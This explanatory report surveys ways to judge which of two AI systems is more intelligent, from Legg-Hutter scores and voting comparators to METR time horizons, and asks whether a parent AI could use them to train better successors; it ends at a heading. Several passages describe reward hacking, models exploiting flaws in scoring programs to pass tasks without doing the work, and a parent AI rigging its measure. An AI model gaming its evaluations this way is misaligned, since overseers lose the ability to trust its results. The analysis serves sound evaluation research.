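# Measuring which of two AI systems is more intelligent, and whether an AI could use the measure to train a more intelligent successor

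## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI makes a better successor, which makes a better one in turn. For decades it was mostly a subject for forecasts and philosophy papers, but it has become a practical matter now that AI companies use their models for part of the work of building the next ones. Whether the process could run by itself depends on whether someone or something can tell which of two systems is better.

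In March 2026, Dan Mitropolsky, a computer scientist at MIT, included two questions in *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) among those "to which we do not have a good answer": how do we know which of two AI models is more intelligent, and is there a closed-loop, self-supervised way for models to make themselves more intelligent? In a closed loop, the results of each round feed the next, and no person adds new material or grades. "Self-supervised" means that the models learn from a signal produced by their own activity.

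Answering the ranking question might supply what the loop lacks. In this report, the parent is the system that makes or trains another, and the successor is the system that results. A parent that can tell which of two systems is more intelligent can produce many candidate successors, or train one for a long time, and keep the best result.

### Good's argument

The idea that machines might build better machines without end goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the more famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could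 design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

This argument depends almost entirely on the word "better". Designers work largely by making candidates, testing them and discarding most of them. A machine that couldn't tell a better machine from a worse one could keep building successors forever without making progress. People may not be able to judge the successors for it either. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, using principles he declined to guess at. If he was right, people would have to judge such a machine by what it does, because nobody could judge it by reading its plans.

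The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He rebuilt Good's argument as a chain of systems, each of which creates another that exceeds its intelligence by at least a fixed amount. He noted that the chain makes sense only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. A philosophy blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) had already objected to Chalmers after a talk that intelligence is hard to define and even harder to measure quantitatively. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a more recent critique, starts with the same problem, arguing that anyone who predicts runaway growth must first say which quantity is growing.

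### How a language model learns

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model text from an enormous collection, compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more likely. Repeating this step many times is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists.

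Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. It also accounts for a growing part of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name. In some post-training, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. The judge can be a person, a program that checks a sum against the known result, or another model.

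*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a simple training run. A small model writes four answers to each question. A stronger model reads each answer and estimates the probability that it wrote the answer itself, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. The training algorithm then subtracts the average of the four rewards from each and divides by their standard deviation. For example, suppose a simpler judge gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and only one of the four answers is correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the small model's weights to make the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the model can then stop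 producing sensible language.

This arithmetic adjusts the weights to produce whatever answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are true or intelligent. If the judge favours long answers, the answers get longer. The run also involved only the post-training of an existing model. A successor built from scratch would also need pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of existing text without a judge.

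### Scores and comparators

A measure of intelligence can be a score or a comparator. A score gives each system its own number, such as the percentage of tasks it solves on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A comparator takes two systems and determines whether the first is at least as intelligent as the second, without giving either a number. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) built comparators modeled on elections. The two agents are the candidates, the environments they act in are the voters, and each environment's vote goes to the agent that earned more reward there. Mitropolsky also proposes a comparator, in which system A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B cannot tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B.

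Any score yields a comparator, because two systems can be compared by their scores. But a comparator may not yield a score, because it need not be transitive. It can rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without ranking A at least as high as C. The same pattern occurs in chess when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. For this reason, *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) also reports averages over a pool of opponents, similar to chess ratings, though these averages depend on which opponents are in the pool. Non-transitivity is a serious problem for self-improvement, because every successor in a long line could beat its own parent while the last still loses to the first.

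A comparator also doesn't measure how much more intelligent one system is than another. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps its logarithm, on which it does not. Both measures put every pair of systems in the same order. So the complaint about quantitative measurement is half right. A parent can pick the better of two successors without a number, but calling the result an explosion rather than a slow approach to a ceiling requires some account of how big the steps are.

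### More intelligence or more time

Some apparent improvements come from giving a model more computing time, without changing its weights. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, it will solve about 97% of such problems, since the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7 to the tenth power, or just under 3%. Letting a model write out longer reasoning before it answers can have a similar effect.

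In the imitation experiments, Mitropolsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro pose as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and asked Claude to spot the impostor. Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn of questioning and 90% after three or more. Anyone who took the one-turn Claude and the three-turn Claude for two different systems would have reported a large improvement. A fair comparison of parent and successor therefore gives both the same computing time, or at least shows how each one's result changes with computing time.

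Chalmers also stipulates that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence. He recounts an older argument about a "speed explosion", in which every two years of design work doubles the speed of computers, and the designers run on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, going from two years to one year to six months and so on. If physics allowed it, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Speed therefore affects how quickly the loop runs, but a loop can keep getting faster without ever producing a better system.

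### Where the measure enters

In the loop, a measure can serve as the reward during training and, after training, as a gate, which is a rule that lets a successor replace its parent only if it scores higher by a set margin. The margin is needed because scores vary by chance. A system that gets 70% of questions right will typically score a point or two above or below that on a fresh set of 1,000, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that the successor is better.

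A gate compares whole systems once per candidate, so a comparator is enough. A reward grades single answers (8,000 in each run of *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*), and those grades keep changing the system being measured. To use the comparison as a reward, someone has to turn it into a grade for one answer, which is why the judge in that experiment had to estimate how likely it was to have written each answer.

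The same experiment shows why one would want both. The average reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on a held-out test often peaked at an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through the run). A held-out test uses tasks kept out of training and selection, so a gain on them cannot come from fitting them. The final copies still did better on it than the starting model. The paper suggests that anyone using the method in practice could compare checkpoints, which amounts to a small gate. That gate would need a measure other than the reward, because a gate that relied on the reward would presumably have picked the last copy every time.

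### What the measure has to do

For the loop to work, the measure must correctly rank systems above the parent's own level. A parent that can recognise only mistakes it would not make itself cannot tell a slightly better successor from a much better one. Pilot runs with few trials show early signs of this problem. When Mitropolsky and colleagues used the weaker models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B to judge other models' imitations, neither could put the models in any order once the test allowed some margin for error, while Claude Opus 4.6 could. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, almost never caught Gemini, however many turns it had. The problem is worst where no easy check exists, but checking is often easier than doing, which is a good reason for hope. A program can test code that it could never have written, and a mediocre mathematician can follow many proofs that only a great one would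 have found.

The measure must also stay accurate while a system is being trained to score well on it. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Fixed tests have a slower version of this problem because, as Mitropolsky points out, well-known tests and their solutions end up on the internet and then in the training data of later models. He thinks imitation contests would avoid this and even improve as they became better known, because models would learn to ask each other sharper questions. His post offers no experiment to support this conjecture.

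Finally, the measure must track the ability to build the next successor. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes several ways it could fail. More intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those shrinking gains would level off about 21% above the starting point, whereas a steady 10% gain per generation would exceed ten times the starting level after 25 generations. In both cases, a comparator would rate each successor as better than its predecessor.

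Chalmers avoids the vagueness of "intelligence" by replacing it with any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. Other abilities that people care about would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with that one. The choice of measure therefore matters, because a line of successors could keep passing a test of general knowledge for several generations without getting any better at training models. The direct way to measure that skill is to have each successor train a model and then test the result, but every measurement requires another full round of training.

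## Deciding what "more intelligent" means

Suppose two systems, A and B, are run in the same three environments. An environment is anything a system can act in and earn reward from, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. A earns 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and B earns 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. We could describe the systems as having different profiles of abilities, without ranking them. We could also count wins, which would favor B because it earns more in two of the three environments. Or we could add up each system's rewards into a single number, but then somebody has to decide how much each environment counts, and for these two systems that decision determines which one scores higher.

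A parent can use a profile to choose which successor to keep only if one successor is ahead on every measure. Otherwise the parent needs a number or a comparator.

### One number for all environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

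Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the infinitely many environments μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment, and this total may never exceed 1. The reward sets the goal, so an environment that gives reward for winning chess games makes winning at chess the goal. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with K = 2 has a weight of 1/4 and one with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8.

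Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights are meant to reward agents that, like most people, choose the simpler pattern.

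The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and not a very simple one. A crude program that keeps a table of the rewards its actions have brought, and usually repeats the best action, scores higher. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how a human would score, since much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

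Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K for an environment requires showing that no shorter program produces the same behaviour, which means knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A search may keep finding shorter programs, but there is generally no way to prove that the latest one is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this and call the formula a definition, not a test. A practical test could generate environment programs at random, run the agent in each, and use the length of each program in place of K.

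The weights are disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for adopting them. Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a K of 100 or less, although almost all environments have a higher K. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. A successor that improved only at tasks more complicated than that, presumably including the training of other models, would score barely higher than its predecessor.

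### The choice of programming language

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula requires one fixed language, which theorists call the reference machine. The table shows K for the three environments from the start of this section in two languages, with the resulting weights in brackets.

| Environment | A earns | B earns | K in language 1 | K in language 2 |
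|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 (0.125) | 3 (0.125) |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 (0.031) | 5 (0.031) |

In language 1, A scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.031, or 0.253, and B scores 0.266. In language 2, A leads by 0.478 to 0.391. The systems are the same, but the program for the first environment is one bit shorter in language 2. That doubles the environment's weight, so A's win there outweighs its losses in the other two.

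Under a well-known theorem, changing the language alters K by at most a constant, because a translator program of fixed length lets one language run any program written in another. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a constant of ten bits can still change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could reorder agents, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

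Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the effect can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. One of their constructions gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, where the agent's first action leads either to the highest reward for ever or to none. All other environments share the remaining 0.1% in their original proportions. An agent that happens to take the right action first scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. With constructions of this kind, they prove that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, can score close to zero under other weights, although by design it earns the highest score under its own. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

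Someone acting in good faith probably wouldn't choose such a language, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes it. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no working definition of a natural one. A rule requiring a short translator to some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard machine. When two systems are close, the choice between ordinary languages can also change which one wins, since one bit was enough in the table. A parent AI that scored its successors this way and also chose the language could make almost any of them win. Benchmark indices, which combine many tests into one figure, involve the same choice of weights on a smaller scale.

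### Environments as voters

One way to avoid the weights is to ignore the size of each win. In Alexander's comparators, which treat environments as voters choosing between two agents, a win by 10,000 counts no more than a win by 0.00001. He argues that this is reasonable because multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 does not really change the environment.

Simple majority voting would not work because it isn't transitive. Say the first environment ranks three agents A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that if a voting rule for finitely many voters always gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares each pair only by the votes on that pair, then one voter dictates the outcome. A dictator environment would be useless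 as a measure of intelligence because, as Alexander proves, in any one environment an agent that ignores everything it observes and plays a fixed list of actions can match any other agent's reward.

Alexander offers another solution, which relies on there being infinitely many environments. It uses an ultrafilter, a collection of sets of environments that count as winning blocs. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement is a winning bloc, but not both. Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc, and so is the overlap of two winning blocs. The overlap rule makes the comparator transitive. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc, and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a winning bloc.

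Nobody can use this method, because logicians have proved that suitable ultrafilters exist but also that no one can give an explicit example. Alexander therefore describes his comparators as purely theoretical. Different ultrafilters can also pick different winners, and every ultrafilter treats environments oddly. However the environments are divided into two groups, one group is a winning bloc, so performance in the other has no effect on the result. Alexander sees the freedom to choose an ultrafilter as an advantage, because reasonable people differ over matters such as how much risk an agent should take. For a parent choosing a successor, though, this choice raises the same problem as choosing weights and is even harder to inspect.

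### Rating an agent by whom it can beat

In 2011, Bill Hibbard proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the opponents it defeats in a game. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes the rules. In each round, the agent, called the predictor, and its opponent, called the evader, each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor tries to match the evader's choice, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor has learned to predict the evader if it matches every time from some round onwards.

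Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by how quickly their computing time grows as the game continues, and higher levels include evaders that compute for longer. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader. For any level, Alexander and Hibbard describe a predictor that reaches it. The predictor searches a list of all possible programs for the first one that would have produced the evader's moves so far within a time limit, then copies that program's next move. It rejects each program after that program's first wrong prediction. This method takes an enormous amount of computing but no insight, which is a reason to doubt that the rating captures what people mean by intelligence.

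The measure has no weights, but someone must still choose how to grade the growth of computing time. Alexander and Hibbard call Hibbard's original choice somewhat arbitrary and show that other choices produce different measures. They also concede that an AI might be poor at this game but very intelligent at other things.

Their most useful result here is that no program can compare every pair of predictors on Hibbard's measure, even without having to score either one. The proof starts with a predictor that always plays 1, a second predictor with a higher rating, and any program M. A third predictor plays like the first until M stops running and like the second from then on. It outranks the first if M eventually stops, and ties with it if M never does. A general method for comparing predictors would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The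 result doesn't rule out comparing particular pairs.

### How efficiently a system learns

A system may do well at a task because it learns quickly or because its makers prepared it thoroughly. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, summarise his complaint that AI research has gone back and forth between treating intelligence as success at specific tasks and treating it as adaptability. A system that excels at chess but can't transfer any of that skill to a related game would count as intelligent by the first standard but not by the second.

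Suppose two systems win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the first is far more intelligent, unless its makers had already built in knowledge of the game. This matters for self-improvement because an AI can always raise its successor's skill by giving it more practice on the test tasks. On Chollet's account that extra practice counts against the successor, and it needn't make the successor any quicker to learn something new.

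A language model has read a large part of the internet, and it's hard to say how much of that was practice for a given task. Somebody also still has to decide which new skills to test.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives quick learners higher scores, since an agent loses reward while it is still learning, but it ignores how much computation the agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Giving both systems equal computing time may make a comparison fair, but on this view it isn't part of the definition of intelligence.

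### The case against a single scale

It may be a mistake to look for the right formula. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they deny that it can be reduced to one quantity without arbitrary choices. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to divide them into types or weigh the types against each other. If one model of general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

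Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few humans would show. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they can respond flexibly to the range of situations people deal with. In people, success at such puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same of machines. Likewise, a bizarre mistake on one task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

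If abilities rise and fall together, most reasonable weightings will agree about which system is ahead, and a single number loses little information. If the correlations are weak, the ranking depends mostly on the choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good evidence that weak correlations are possible, drawing on animals, people with unusual patterns of ability and the way AI is built. This evidence doesn't establish how strong the correlations are among successive versions of one model, which differ much less than a person and an octopus do.

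Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reject the more basic idea that intelligence belongs to an agent alone. They give the analogy of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not separately. In their view, the disposition to perform a task successfully likewise belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents, so changing the context will generally change the performance. They conclude that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that there is no common scale for different agents.

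This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank systems once and for all, but less so for a parent with a definite job in mind. Barack and Jaegle allow that performance on a task can range from dismal to optimal, so "better at training models, with these tools and this much computing" can still mean something. They rule out concluding from better performance on a task that a system is "more intelligent" in general.

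### At least as good at everything

One general ranking survives these objections. A ranks at least as high as B if it does at least as well in every environment, and strictly higher if it also does better in at least one. No choice of weights can then put B ahead of A, because differences that are never negative can't add up to a negative total. The ranking is also transitive. But it is only a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked, including the two systems in the table, since A does better in the first environment and B does better in the others.

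*Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also proposes a partial order over agents, based on how uniformly they succeed as their sensory inputs become more complex. It argues on theoretical grounds that evaluation becomes less reliable as the evaluator and the evaluated system differ more in what they sense and how they interpret it. If that is right, a parent AI's evaluations would be least reliable for the successors that differ most from it.

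No agent ranks strictly above another if the higher-ranked agent must be at least as good in every environment that a program can describe. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call buddy environments. To show that A is not strictly better than B, they find a history after which the two choose different actions. They then construct an environment that replays this history, gives the highest reward forever to an agent that acts as B does, and gives nothing to an agent that acts as A does. B does better than A in this environment, so A is not at least as good in all of them. Buddy environments are simple, so limiting the comparison to a smaller class of environments may not help.

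A clear winner is more likely when the list of tasks is finite, but still unlikely. A chess program and a self-driving car are unranked if the list includes both chess and driving. A pocket calculator beats a person at arithmetic and loses at nearly everything else, so they are unranked too, although almost everyone would call the person more intelligent. For two equally good systems with independent results and no ties, the chance that one of them wins all of ten tasks is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%.

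A successor resembles its parent, so it has a better chance of matching or beating it on every task. If that chance were 95% on each task, independently of the others, the successor would match or beat its parent on all of 20 tasks about 36% of the time, and on all of 100 tasks about 0.6% of the time. Real results aren't independent, which would usually raise these percentages, but a single lost skill is still enough to leave the pair unranked.

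One fix is to allow small losses, but the resulting rule isn't transitive. Suppose a parent accepts any successor that is better overall and no more than one point worse on any task. After 20 generations that each passed this test, a skill could have fallen by 20 points. Comparing each successor with the original system as well as with its parent would catch that decline, but would also reject more candidates.

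## Ranking two systems by tests and by contests

Nobody can run two systems on every possible task, so people rank them on a sample. In a test, an examiner chooses the tasks and a scoring rule, runs both systems with the same tools and computing budget, and calculates how much the scores could have varied by chance. In a contest, which needs no answer key, two systems answer the same request or play each other at a game, and a judge or the rules of the game determine the winner.

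### How big a gap has to be

If system A solves 105 of 200 tasks and system B solves 95, A leads by 52.5% to 47.5%. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between it and the score the system would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.5 percentage points for each system here.

Both scores have this error, so the 5-point gap between them has a standard error of 5 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in three. To meet the usual 5% standard of evidence, A would need a lead of nearly 10 points, or the same 5-point lead on about 770 tasks.

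If both systems attempted the same tasks, the examiner can often compare them more reliably by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose A and B agree on 180 of the 200, and A solves 15 of the other 20 while B solves 5. The gap is still 5 points, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. If they had disagreed on 100 tasks and split them 55 to 45, the gap would be the same but the evidence would be much weaker. A successor usually shares most of its parent's successes and failures, so this method suits comparing the two, which is the comparison that matters for self-improvement. The method assumes that nobody picked the successor for its score on these tasks, since the best of many candidates usually owes part of its lead to luck.

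Running each task several times removes only some of the luck from a comparison of two systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs average out luck only on the mixed third, and they don't show whether a different set of tasks would have suited the other system better.

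### Joining tests of different difficulty

A score of 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

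Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a = 1, it rises to 73% for a test-taker one unit above the difficulty and 88% for one two units above. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that make the observed results most probable.

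A test stops being useful once systems nearly solve it because, under this formula, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P). That product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and about 0.05 at 95%, so about five questions that a system gets right 95% of the time give as much information as one that it gets right half the time.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It treats each benchmark as a single question with its own difficulty and slope, and uses a model's score on the benchmark in place of the probability P.

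This lets the index compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model 1 scores 50% and model 2 scores 88% on an easy benchmark, and model 2 scores 12% and model 3 scores 50% on a hard one. If a = 1 for both benchmarks, model 2 is two units above model 1, and model 3 is two units above model 2. Model 3 should therefore score about 98% on the easy benchmark, although nobody ran it there.

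The results don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are, so Epoch set both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A ten-point lead can be interpreted only through the scores the formula predicts from it. The formula also assumes that a single ability lies behind all the results, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. Recent progress may indeed have been uneven. Epoch found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, and warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

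### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI's ability in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on each task and runs the AI on the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve like the one above, with the logarithm of the human time in place of the difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

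For example, if a model has a two-hour horizon and its odds of success fall by 40% each time the task length doubles, the curve gives it a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, about 38% on a four-hour task and 63% on a one-hour task. The two hours describe how hard the task is for a person. When the AI succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that relies partly on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

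These figures became very uncertain during 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks as unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

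A poor estimate of a horizon can still give a good ranking. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but that nobody could tell by how much. Errors in the human times tend to move every model's horizon in the same direction. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

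The same multiple of human time can be a larger advance for an AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how hard METR's tasks were for 26 AIs, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A parent that chose the successor with the larger multiple could easily pick the one that had improved less.

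The horizon also applies to a particular kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be scored by a program. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites such data from OpenAI and Google as evidence that the METR chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. The two sets of hours aren't strictly comparable, but a gap between half a day and a working week is large enough to matter.

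Models show a similar weakness on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that in the November update METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A parent that can't design a useful evaluation has to judge its successors with one that people supply.

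### What the set-up adds to the score

A language model needs other software, called a harness or scaffold, to act in the world. The harness gives the model tools, passes on its actions and controls how much of the earlier work remains in the model's context. A better harness can therefore raise a score without any change to the model's weights.

A parent and its successor should run in the same harness. Otherwise, the parent could improve the harness and credit the gain to the successor's weights. If the successor comes with a better harness, it makes sense to test the parent in that one too.

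Identical settings can still be unfair, though, because they may suit one model better. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from Bowman and Schiefer's time at Anthropic, Schiefer describes large differences between the instructions that worked for GPT-4 and those that worked for Claude. Bowman adds that when a team fails to get some ability out of a model, he isn't very confident that the ability is missing. To address this, METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small development set, then runs the test on separate tasks. This gives each model a chance to do well, but a model may score higher because its examiners spent longer on tuning.

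The computing budget can also determine which system ranks higher. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but one step lower the leading models tied at 62, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Companies define their settings differently, so an examiner has to hold the cost or the number of words constant rather than match settings by name.

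Cheating can change the ranking too. A model may find a flaw in the scoring program and pass a task without doing the work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to look for such runs, then has to decide how to count them. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate of the model's ability, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out gives a result in between. If one system cheats more often than the other, this choice can determine which ranks higher.

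Someone who wants to know whether the model will do honest work should count cheating as failure. Doing so can understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. It is better to fix the tasks and run them again, although a more capable model may still find flaws that the examiners missed.

### Testing above the examiner's level

An ordinary answer key limits a test to problems that somebody has already solved. An examiner can test a system that may be more capable than the examiner by using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, nobody has a practical way to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a computer can instantly check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

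Mathematics has many such problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds unsolved, and the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős is built around them. Some ask for an example with certain properties, which a short program can check. For others, a system can write its proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a proof produced in this way by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The proof could be checked without an examiner who already knew the solution, and the systems could not have memorised it from an answer key.

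The checker can't detect when a formal statement differs from the intended problem. In late 2025, Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 whose wording made it easier than the version in an earlier paper. A problem listed as open may also have a forgotten published solution, and finding it tests searching more than proving. Unsolved problems are also a poor way to rank two systems if neither solves any, or if one solves two and the other solves one. They work best in a collection that also includes easier problems, so that both systems succeed on some and fail on others.

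Most work has no checker like Lean. "Sandwiching", which Bowman credits to Cotra, tests whether an examiner can judge work beyond their own ability. In Bowman's example, people without medical training teach a model to predict diagnoses from patients' records and decide when it has learned the task. Doctors then review the results. If the doctors find them poor, the method of judging has failed. The experiment needs people who know more than the model, so it can't directly validate a method for systems that are better than everyone. Bowman worries that a method might work for current models and fail for later ones.

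### Ratings from contests

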